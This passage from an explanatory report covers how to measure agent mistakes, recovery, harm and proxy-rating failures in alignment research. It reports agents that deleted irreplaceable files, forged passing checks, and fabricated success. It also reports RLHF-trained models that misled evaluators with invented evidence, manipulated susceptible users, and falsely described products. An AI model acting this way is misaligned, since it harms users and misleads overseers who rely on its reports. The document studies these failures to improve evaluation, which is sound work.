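A success rate counts each run of up to 200 steps only as a pass or a fail. Reading the run step by step can show where the agent went wrong, whether it noticed and repaired the mistake, and what damage it did along the way. Alignment training could change any of these without changing the success rate, and all of them matter to Maria.

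Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in this way. The runs comprised 565 software repairs, 102 biological data analyses and 1,851 terminal tasks, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so current agents may have different rates.

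### Marking the first mistake

Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to something, rather than only reading a file or a page.
- The choice is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- The choice takes the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The second condition rules out judging the agent in hindsight. Maria's assistant makes a mistake if it books the wrong night when her dates are in the chat, but not if it books a hotel in Faro that closes the next day. In practice, the third condition means that the run is off course until a later step corrects it. It can't be meant literally, because then no agent could recover from a mistake.

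Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step came first. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a kappa of 0.77 means that the annotators agreed about 88 percent of the time. That is good for such a difficult judgment, but at least for the science tasks the annotators could also see suggestions from language models, which may have nudged both towards the same step.

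A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the terminal and software runs into root faults, which originate with the agent, and consequences of earlier mistakes. If the assistant misreads Maria's travel date, that is a root fault, and three failed searches for trains on the wrong day are its consequences. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands, made up 45 percent of all mistakes but only 24 percent of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35 percent of all mistakes and 46 percent of first mistakes. A developer who counted every mistake equally would therefore spend too much effort on rejected commands. HORIZON's failure categories can't show this difference because Wang and colleagues assign them to whole failed runs.

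Separating root errors from their consequences is less certain than identifying the first mistake, since two judge models agreed on the separation with a kappa of only 0.64. *DeFA* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which an error counts as the root only if a correct choice at that step, followed by normal execution, would have turned failure into success. In *DeFA*, a language model judges this by reading the run, but a developer could instead restore the state before the step, correct the choice, and let the agent continue.

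### Recovery, silent failure and stickiness

Three measures follow directly from the labels. Here are five invented runs, in which R is a right step and W a wrong one:

| Run | Steps | Task solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R R R R R | Yes |
| 2 | R W R R R | Yes |
| 3 | R W W W R | No |
| 4 | R R R W W | No |
| 5 | R R R R R | No |

An agent *recovers* if it makes a mistake and still solves the task. Runs 2, 3 and 4 contain a mistake, and of these only run 2 succeeds, so the recovery rate is one third.

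A failure is *silent* if the failed run's last step is right. Two of the three failures, runs 3 and 5, are silent.

The *stickiness ratio* compares how often a wrong step follows a wrong step with how often one follows a right step:

$$\text{stickiness} = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{previous step wrong})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{previous step right})}.$$

In the table, 3 of the 15 steps that follow a right step are wrong (20 percent), compared with 3 of the 5 steps that follow a wrong step (60 percent). The error rate is therefore 3 times as high after a wrong step.

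Rahman and colleagues marked the first mistake in about 1,120 of their runs. The agents recovered in 30.5 percent of those runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5 percent. About 84 percent of failures in the terminal and software tasks were silent. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a right step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one, roughly 14 times as often. In terminal tasks, the rate rose from 5.3 to 58.1 percent, roughly 11 times as often.

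The overall recovery rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents recovered in 72 percent of the software runs with a mistake and 19 percent of the terminal runs with a mistake, which were about three times as common. With equal numbers of each, the same agents would have recovered about 45 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a software agent can run tests to find its mistake and confirm the repair. Planning a trip has few such tests, so Maria's assistant may be closer to the terminal agents.

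Agents that noticed their mistake recovered hardly more often than those that didn't. The recovery rate was 76 percent for both groups in software tasks, and 18 percent versus 16 percent in terminal tasks. Noticing may still help, since agents may mainly notice serious mistakes, which are harder to repair.

The silent failures also include every failed run in which no step was marked wrong, like run 5, and these made up about 43 percent of all failures. Among the rest, roughly seven in ten still ended on a right step. But that step may have been only to submit the work, so the measure doesn't show how often a user would have been fooled.

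A mistake can be more likely after another mistake even if neither causes the other. Suppose that the chance of a mistake at each step is 1 percent in nine runs out of ten and 50 percent in the tenth, and that no mistake affects later steps. Across all runs, the chance of a mistake is then 43 percent after a wrong step and 3.6 percent after a right one, a ratio of about 12. Mistakes surely do cause others in real runs, but measuring how many requires planting a mistake in some runs and comparing them with otherwise identical ones.

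### Harm in runs that pass

Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions in every run, including those that solved the task. In one run that passed, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. They found 65 unsafe actions in all. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. Agents had taken an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 of more than 1,000 solved runs, depending on which language model judged them. Some agents also faked results, for example by writing a placeholder instead of a solution or forging a passing check.

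First-mistake labels wouldn't have caught most of this harm. More than half of the unsafe actions were on steps that the annotators had labelled right, because the labels measure progress on the task. A step that deletes someone's files to make room for a program can count as progress, so harm needs a separate audit.

An agent can also cause harm by failing to repair an earlier mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how various models continued from states saved just after agents had made real mistakes. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's test left the original mistake in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment.

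### Rates from different studies are hard to compare

Other researchers define these terms differently. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) count an agent as recovered once it fixes the error, whether or not it completes the task. By that definition, agents recovered from 54.8 percent of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. Even when agents fixed every error in a run, they completed the task only 60 percent of the time. This definition therefore gives a higher rate than counting completed tasks.

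The definition of a mistake matters as much. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 terminal runs and found that 71 percent of the successful ones contained an error that the agent overcame. Rahman and colleagues found such errors in only 23 percent of successful terminal runs, although both groups used many of the same models. A stricter definition of a mistake probably explains much of the gap. A before-and-after comparison must therefore use the same definition and the same group of annotators for both checkpoints.

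Zhao, Li and colleagues also separate three moments in a failed run. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the agent was past the point of any observed recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. About 31 percent of the decisive errors began with an unchecked assumption, and another 15 percent with a neglected requirement. In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent fabricated success, usually once it was past the point of recovery. Such an agent would be most likely to tell Maria that everything was booked when her plan could no longer be saved.

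### Can a model find the first mistake?

People can't read hundreds of steps for every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether models could. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 runs with human-verified labels. Six models read each run and tried to name the first wrong step. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in which they named exactly the right step.

| Judge | Software | Terminal | Science |
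|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 32.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 22.7 | 52.6 |

The science runs are much shorter, and only 38 of them failed. The judges often came close to the exact step, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in about half of the software runs. People also disagree about which step it is, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard. Newer models may do better.

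The scores overstate how well judges recognize that a run contains a mistake somewhere, which makes the task look easier than it is. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of bad runs a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best judge scored 69.9 on software tasks and 88.2 on terminal tasks. But 51 percent of the software runs and 75 percent of the terminal runs were bad, so a judge that marked every run as bad without reading it would score about 68 and 86.

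Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, did better with suitable training. It learned from 1,904 labelled runs, first by imitating written analyses and then by reinforcement learning. For runs with a mistake, most of its reward was the share of correct steps it did not flag multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that called every step correct would therefore earn nothing from this part of the reward, whereas averaging the two shares would give it half credit.

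Rahman and colleagues report that Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. They also used Scout to choose the best of several attempts by an agent, which raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scout was trained on runs from the same two families of benchmarks, so familiarity may explain part of its gains. On the science tasks, which were absent from its training, the gain was 3.1 points.

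Scout improved these results without changing the agent, so researchers comparing checkpoints have to treat such a verifier as part of the scaffold.

### A before-and-after comparison

To learn what alignment training changes, researchers can apply these labels to two checkpoints that differ only in that training:

1. Give both checkpoints the same tasks, several times each, and keep everything else fixed.
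2. Remove model names from the runs, mix them, and hide whether each one succeeded. An annotator who knows that a run failed will look harder for a mistake. Writing style may still reveal the checkpoint, so annotators should also guess which one they are reading, to show whether the blinding worked.
3. Have two people mark the first mistake in each run, and whether the agent noticed it unprompted, noticed it only after an error message, or never did.
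4. Audit every run for harm, including the successful ones.
5. Compare the checkpoints on first mistakes, recovery, detection and harm, and allow for repeated attempts at the same task.

The best way to compare how soon agents make their first mistake is to measure the share of runs still free of mistakes after 10, 20 or 50 steps. Averaging the step at which the first mistake occurs would leave out the runs that never had one.

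Recovery rates can mislead because training also changes which mistakes occur. Suppose the old checkpoint makes a mistake in 60 of 100 tasks. Thirty of the mistakes are easy to repair and 30 are hard, and it recovers from all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The new checkpoint avoids the easy mistakes but still makes the 30 hard ones, and it recovers from 6 of them. Its recovery rate is lower, at 20 percent instead of 50, even though it makes fewer mistakes and is better at repairing the hard ones.

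The solution is to start both checkpoints from the same mistakes, as Dokme and colleagues did with 12 models and 129 saved states. In tasks with a user, they counted a recovery as complete only if the agent fixed the mistake, finished the task, damaged nothing else and told the user. GPT 6.1 Sol managed this in 16 percent of cases without help, although some of the mistakes were impossible to fix. Telling models that they had made a mistake, or where it was, hardly changed how often most of them fixed it, but giving them a repair plan helped considerably. The same design could show whether alignment training makes an agent better at noticing mistakes or only at carrying out repairs.

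Harm is the hardest outcome to compare because it is rare. If the rate of harm fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, each checkpoint would need about 4,000 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Tasks that make harmful actions more likely, such as those run on a nearly full disk, would need fewer runs, but they measure how often harm occurs under those conditions, not in everyday use.

The following invented results for 100 travel plans show why this work is worthwhile:

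| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that work | 60 | 60 |
| Failed plans that the agent reports as failed | 32 | 4 |
| Failed plans that the agent presents as finished | 8 | 36 |
| Working plans with an unwanted, non-refundable booking | 0 | 5 |

Checkpoints A and B both have a success rate of 60 percent. Suppose a working plan saves the traveller five hours, an admitted failure wastes one hour, and a hidden failure wastes eight because the traveller discovers it at the station. Checkpoint A then saves an average of about two hours per plan, and checkpoint B saves about five minutes, not counting the unwanted bookings.

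Real checkpoints with similar scores can also behave differently. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three versions of a model that were fine-tuned differently and then given the same reinforcement learning. They reached similar final accuracy but used tools in sharply different ways.

### What the published comparisons show

No published study seems to run the full protocol. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning on whole runs. Both versions acted from identical positions in a grid game, where the researchers could calculate the value of every move, and in a coding task with automatic tests.

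The trained version chose the better action in only 42.8 percent of positions in the game and 46.8 percent in the coding task. After the researchers planted a mistake, those figures rose to 65.7 and 67.3 percent. From those positions, it also succeeded more often than the other version, by 51.3 to 38.6 percent in the game and 38.5 to 22.9 percent in the coding task. Training therefore made the agent better at recovering from mistakes but did not improve its average step.

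However, recovery takes time. When Zhu and colleagues gave each version eight attempts at each coding task, the trained version succeeded at least once on 59.0 percent of tasks and the original on 48.3 percent. With a quarter of the turns, the figures were 29.2 percent for the trained version and 34.0 percent for the original. Someone like Maria, who may give up after a few exchanges, could be worse off with the trained agent. Varying the number of turns during training removed this drawback on the coding tasks.

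Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, used a language model to mark mistakes on τ²-bench and BFCL. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of mistakes Qwen3-8B made but left its recovery rate largely unchanged. This differs from Zhu and colleagues' result but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because each version of the model had to recover from its own mistakes, and those that remained after training may have been harder to repair.

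Other comparisons are also mixed. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved recovery from failed commands, although this remained the agent's weakest ability. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the starting model's scores by no more than one point when tools returned planted errors. The training examples may matter more than the method, since flawless demonstrations don't show an agent what to do after a mistake. According to *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), flawless demonstrations improved an agent's choice of tools but raised its error rate, while demonstrations that included failed attempts and repairs lowered the error rate.

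None of these studies combined blind human labels with an audit of harm. The evidence that alignment training can improve recovery is promising, but it comes from small models, mostly trained with task rewards. It doesn't show how preference training affects recovery, or whether either kind of training makes agents less likely to cause harm.

### Mistakes in conversation

The same scheme can work for conversations, but the definition of a mistake has to change. An assistant can let Maria down without touching a file or booking anything, and sometimes by leaving something out. Annotators therefore need a rule for which turn to mark:

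| Mistake | Example | First turn to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about the user | Planning hill walks for two fit adults | The turn that relies on the assumption without stating it |
| Forgotten constraint | Suggesting a hotel up a long flight of steps after Maria has mentioned her father's knee | The turn that breaks the constraint |
| Question not asked | Booking non-refundable rooms without asking who is travelling | The turn that commits Maria to something the answer could change |

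The first kind covers the early guesses that Laban and colleagues blame for models getting lost. It overlaps with the third, since an assistant often assumes what it could have asked. Annotators could record a missing question only when asking was worth the user's time, by the test $pL > c$ from the previous section. They should also judge each turn by what the assistant had been told by then. A suggestion that ignores the knee is a failure to ask on the first evening, when the assistant can't know about it, but a forgotten constraint on the fourth. If Maria changes her dates, her assistant's earlier suggestions weren't mistakes, but repeating them would be.

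To measure recovery, annotators should count separately the mistakes that the assistant repaired on its own, those it repaired after Maria objected, and those she had to repair herself. Simulated users who object promptly and patiently will make recovery look easier than it is with real users.

Detection should include telling the user about the mistake, because an assistant that quietly corrects a hotel date may leave Maria with the wrong date in her calendar. In the experiment by Dokme and colleagues, GPT 6.1 Sol told the simulated customer about the mistake in 74 percent of its τ²-bench runs without a repair plan, and no other model did so in more than 6 percent.

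A silent failure is one that the user discovers only after the conversation has ended, as when a traveler learns at the hotel desk that her booking is wrong. The transcript may contain no sign of the failure, so researchers would have to check the bookings or ask her after the trip. She is also the best judge of which mistakes wasted her time, but independent annotators can better judge what the assistant could have known.

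## Can ratings and scores rise while the help does not?

Maria may give her assistant five stars on the evening she books a hotel, then later find out that it has no lift. If the developer trains on ratings like hers, the next version will be better at earning five stars, but not necessarily at finding hotels. User ratings, automatic checks and LLM judges are all proxies, meaning measurements that stand in for the outcome a person wants. Training raises the proxy but may not improve the outcome.

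Suppose a reply's score is $S = Y + e$, where $Y$ is its real benefit and $e$ is the scorer's error. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, the expected benefit of a reply with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the benefit and the error. If they are equal, half of any gain in score is real. That is disappointing but harmless, since pushing the score higher still helps. Real damage requires replies that raise the score by lowering the benefit. A false assurance that the hotel has a lift does exactly that, because it pleases Maria in the evening and leaves her father on the stairs a month later.

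### Persuading the people who check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such replies. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have reliable answer keys, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

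The trained models had 7 billion parameters. Two reward models scored the answers to questions, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the work came from the model before or after training.

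| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. When evaluators judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward, they were right less than half the time. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after that training, people accepted 41.0 percent of the earlier answers and 65.1 percent of the later ones, so a different mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the change. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the passage or invented it. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

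Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because a correct verdict paid twice as much as an incorrect one. The models' small size might explain it, since a small model that can't get much better at a hard task has little way to gain more approval except by persuasion. A current model can often gain approval by being right, but it will also argue more skillfully when it is wrong, so the results don't show whether the problem has become better or worse since 2024.

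Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2 percent were susceptible, and treated the others normally. An average rating would hardly reveal this. On a scale from 1 to 5, a change confined to 2 percent of users can move the average by at most 0.08 points, and here the average would rise, because the manipulated users are pleased.

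An assistant can also win approval by giving in to the user, and a long conversation gives it many chances to do so. Suppose Maria insists on the second, tenth and thirtieth turns that the last train leaves Faro at eleven, when it leaves at nine. If the assistant corrects her early on but agrees with her later, her repeated objections may have caused the change. To measure this, researchers could have the user object at various turns, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and report how often the assistant yields in each case. Both kinds of objection are needed because a model that never yields would pass a test made up only of wrong ones. Researchers would also need to compare conversations of equal length without earlier disagreements, since the assistant may just have lost track of the timetable. Wen and colleagues had people judge single answers, so their experiment couldn't detect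 this effect.

### Rating after the consequences

A rater who already knows how things turned out is harder to fool. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea, which they tested with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant sees a table of three products with their prices and features, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves, and the benefit is

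$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing,} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks what the customer needs,} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A customer who pays 1,200 dollars when a suitable television costs 900 gets 0.75.

When training used ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average benefit fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had it, though neither did.

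The cause is visible in what each kind of rating measures. Let $a$ be the customer's choice and $s$ the facts that determine how it turns out, such as the television's true resolution. Then

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s,a)\big], \qquad \text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,a)\big].$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after reading the reply, and $P$ is a prediction by a separate model that hasn't seen the reply. The assistant can raise the immediate rating by changing $b$, but it can't change $P$ by persuasion. In practice, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the rater gives a rating.

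With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and the benefit rose throughout training, and the benefit ended above zero. The same pattern appeared with restaurant and course recommendations. Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Training on immediate ratings made the model less truthful than it was at the start, and training with hindsight made it more truthful, even though both used only shopping tasks. In an online study with people, hindsight training improved both the benefit and satisfaction.

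The results are clear, but the setting was artificial. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. The customers also had no other source of information, which makes lying more effective than it would be with Maria, who can look up the hotel.

The assistant can exploit the separate model's errors. If that model wrongly predicts that every hotel in Lisbon has a lift, an assistant that steers Maria to one without a lift earns a good hindsight rating. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors don't harm the assistant's incentives because the assistant can't influence them, but it can benefit from an error without influencing it. Ratings from real travelers after their trips would avoid this problem but would take much longer to collect. Even those ratings miss what a traveler never discovers, such as a better hotel around the corner at half the price.

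### What checks and judges overlook

Flattery doesn't affect automatic checks, but they can make the same mistake every time. Caban's example is a check that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France, so it always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." As described earlier, τ-bench's results are only weakly related to people's judgments. An agent can also pass a terminal task after deleting someone's files.

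LLM judges read for meaning, so they do better than word matching, though not as well as people. Caban cites an experiment by Gurram on agents that use tools, in which two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.835. Their agreement with automatic graders was much lower:

| Grader | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.049 |
| Panel of three language models | 0.432 |
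| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.567 |

The panel did worse than the single judge, so adding judges doesn't reliably help. Judges can also produce false evidence for their verdicts. When Caban had three language models classify 55 papers and quote a sentence to support each verdict, 8 to 10 percent of the quotations were not in the paper.

A judge model's bias towards its own writing is more serious for comparisons between models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones, so researchers need a reference, such as blinded experts, to measure the bias. If model A, acting as judge, picks its own answers over B's in 62 percent of pairs and the experts pick A's in 52 percent, the excess is 10 percentage points. Running the same test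 with B as judge shows whether the excess comes from self-preference or from a taste both models share, such as for long answers, that favors A.

Graders who check only how the work looks will miss some faults. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a case in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D design. A grader had to open the 3D model file and inspect the geometry to catch it.

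That case comes from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, while the best agent at the index's launch managed 2.5 percent. Agents have clearly become more helpful here, though the newer ones also had a better scaffold, which included a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would before the first agent revised it. People still judged most of the finished projects worse than the professional's, so an AI critic's approval doesn't guarantee that a client would accept the work.

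### Index scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top. In Hong's test, these two and four other models did tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

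Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index, above Fable 5.1. But the two models tied at 65 percent on the work tasks, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In November, two models that tied on the index were 17 points apart on the work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra also has a higher index score than GPT-6 Astra but the same average on the work tasks. If the tasks and grading were comparable in the two rounds, Astra's index score rose while its help to Epoch didn't.

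That conclusion needs some caution because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap is then 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the true gap could easily be 5 or 30 points. The gap also doesn't show that anyone trained a model to score well on the index. Two models can reach the same index average through different strengths, and Epoch's work may happen to need the strengths Fable 5.2 has. And since the two models come from different developers, the comparison can't show what alignment training contributed.

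The percentages are easy to misread. A score of 65 percent means that the output met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee, and Hong and colleagues count it as a failed task because someone still has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Someone who read only the write-up might have approved the work.

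The AA-Briefcase benchmark shows the same gap between meeting most requirements and meeting all of them. Its projects are built from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files, and would take people weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks.

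Epoch's averages also leave out some of the model's successes. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the average low even as the model does more of the work.

Public benchmarks raise the further problem that developers can prepare for them. GDPval tests professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, has extended it with new tasks, and its leaderboard gives scores on both versions, in percent:

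| Model | Public version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 |

Fable 5 lost 13 points on the new tasks and the other models lost 23 to 27, which moved Fable 5 from last place to first. Harder tasks could explain a similar fall for every model, but they don't readily explain this difference. Preparation for the public version is a plausible reason, although the new tasks may also suit Fable 5 better.

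Even a benchmark that nobody has prepared for can be narrower than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean a model could do the whole job. Maria's task was never well defined, and the father's bad knee would probably be in the first line of a benchmark version.

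### Do measurement errors multiply?

A test with simulated users and an LLM judge can go wrong in its tasks, its users and its verdicts. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban argues that these errors compound:

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3,$$

where each $V$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the tasks ($V_1$), the simulated users ($V_2$) and the judge ($V_3$) do their part. If they lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of the signal, at most $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.42$ remains. Caban calls this a conceptual bound rather than a theorem.

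For random errors, the multiplication is right. Suppose that one stage of the test reverses each verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the agent or the task. A true success rate $p$ then appears as

$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

so the stage shrinks any difference between two agents by the factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Three stages that reverse 15, 10 and 12.5 percent of verdicts shrink it by exactly Caban's 0.42. A true lead of 10 points appears as 4.2 points. The better agent still comes out ahead on average, and a researcher can make up for the shrinkage with about $1/0.42^2 \approx 5.7$ times as many tasks.

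Biased errors add rather than multiply. If the judge also adds 5 points to the weaker agent's score because that agent's style matches its own, the stronger agent's 4.2-point lead becomes a 0.8-point deficit, and more tasks only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Biases can also cancel. Simulated users who inflate success by 8 points and an answer key that wrongly fails 8 percent of runs would together give the correct success rate, so the product isn't a true upper limit. Even when the errors at each stage look random, a later stage can correct all of an earlier stage's wrong verdicts by reversing exactly those verdicts.

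Another problem with the formula is that it multiplies three different kinds of quantity: an overlap between distributions of tasks, a correlation between outcomes, and a rate of agreement between judges. The product isn't guaranteed to mean anything. Caban also couldn't calculate it for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper. In four of them a fixed program does the grading, so there is no second judge to agree with, and in the other nobody had published a comparison of the grader with people.

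One of the published factors also looks wrong. Caban sets $V_1$ at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but bases it on the airline tasks, 38 percent of which an agent passes by doing nothing. The retail figure is 6 percent, which would make $V_1$ 0.94. Multiplied by Caban's $V_2$ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English, this gives 0.83 instead of 0.55.

These objections change the practical lesson but don't refute it. Researchers should check whether the errors at each stage favor one of the checkpoints being compared, as they should with simulated users.

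### What a study should report

If a developer claims that a new checkpoint helps people more, the study should include ratings from both during and after the task. Here are invented average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for two versions of Maria's assistant:

| | On the evening of booking | After the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Older checkpoint | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Newer checkpoint | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The newer checkpoint's ratings are half a point higher in the evening and a tenth of a point lower after the trip, so it has become better at pleasing people and no better at planning. The study has to report how many travelers answered each time. If nearly everyone rates the chat but only a third respond after the trip, the late ratings may come mostly from people with a complaint. Bad weather will also lower some late ratings, but it should affect both checkpoints equally if the researchers assign travelers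 to checkpoints at random.

Where an answer key exists, researchers should report approval of right and wrong answers separately, as Wen and colleagues did. An overall approval rate can rise either because the assistant is right more often or because its wrong answers are more convincing.

At least one outcome should play no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint, because delayed ratings become one more proxy once developers train on them. For Maria, the held-out outcome could be whether every booking was valid on the day, or what she can do without the assistant. The second measure can reveal harm that a rating of the help itself would miss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved performance while people had it. But after about ten minutes of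 help, those who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

Finally, experts who don't know which checkpoint produced the work should grade a sample of it, with enough time to open the files and test the bookings. If an LLM judge grades the rest, the study should report how well the judge agrees with these experts after correcting for chance. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluation reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic, and proposes that Krippendorff's alpha, one such statistic, should be at least 0.80 before scores are used to decide whether to deploy a model.

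Studies should also report how much the experts agree with each other. Caban describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of models' replies about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists evidently didn't share a standard for a safe reply. Averaging their ratings would hide this behind a precise-looking number, and no judge can learn a standard from them until they share one.

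## What do trials with real people show, and how should they be designed?

A trial that gives some people an agent and others none measures the value of the whole system, including the pretrained model, the alignment training, the tools and the prompt. A trial that gives everyone an agent and varies only the checkpoint measures the value of the training. If $Y$ is a group's average outcome, the two are related by

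$$Y_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{none}} = (Y_{\text{old}} - Y_{\text{none}}) + (Y_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose travelers like Maria save four hours by using the newest assistant instead of a guidebook. If an earlier checkpoint would have saved them three and a half hours, the extra training saves them half an hour. Training can also save time when the assistant is still slower than the guidebook. If people take three hours longer with the earlier checkpoint than with the guidebook, and one hour longer with the newest, the extra training saves them two hours.

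Most trials seem to compare AI with no AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run trials with people for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized comparisons of people with and without access to a language model. METR's trials with software developers and a large British trial of medical advice, both described below, also compared AI with no AI. The CollabLLM user study and the one by Suh and colleagues instead compared model checkpoints.

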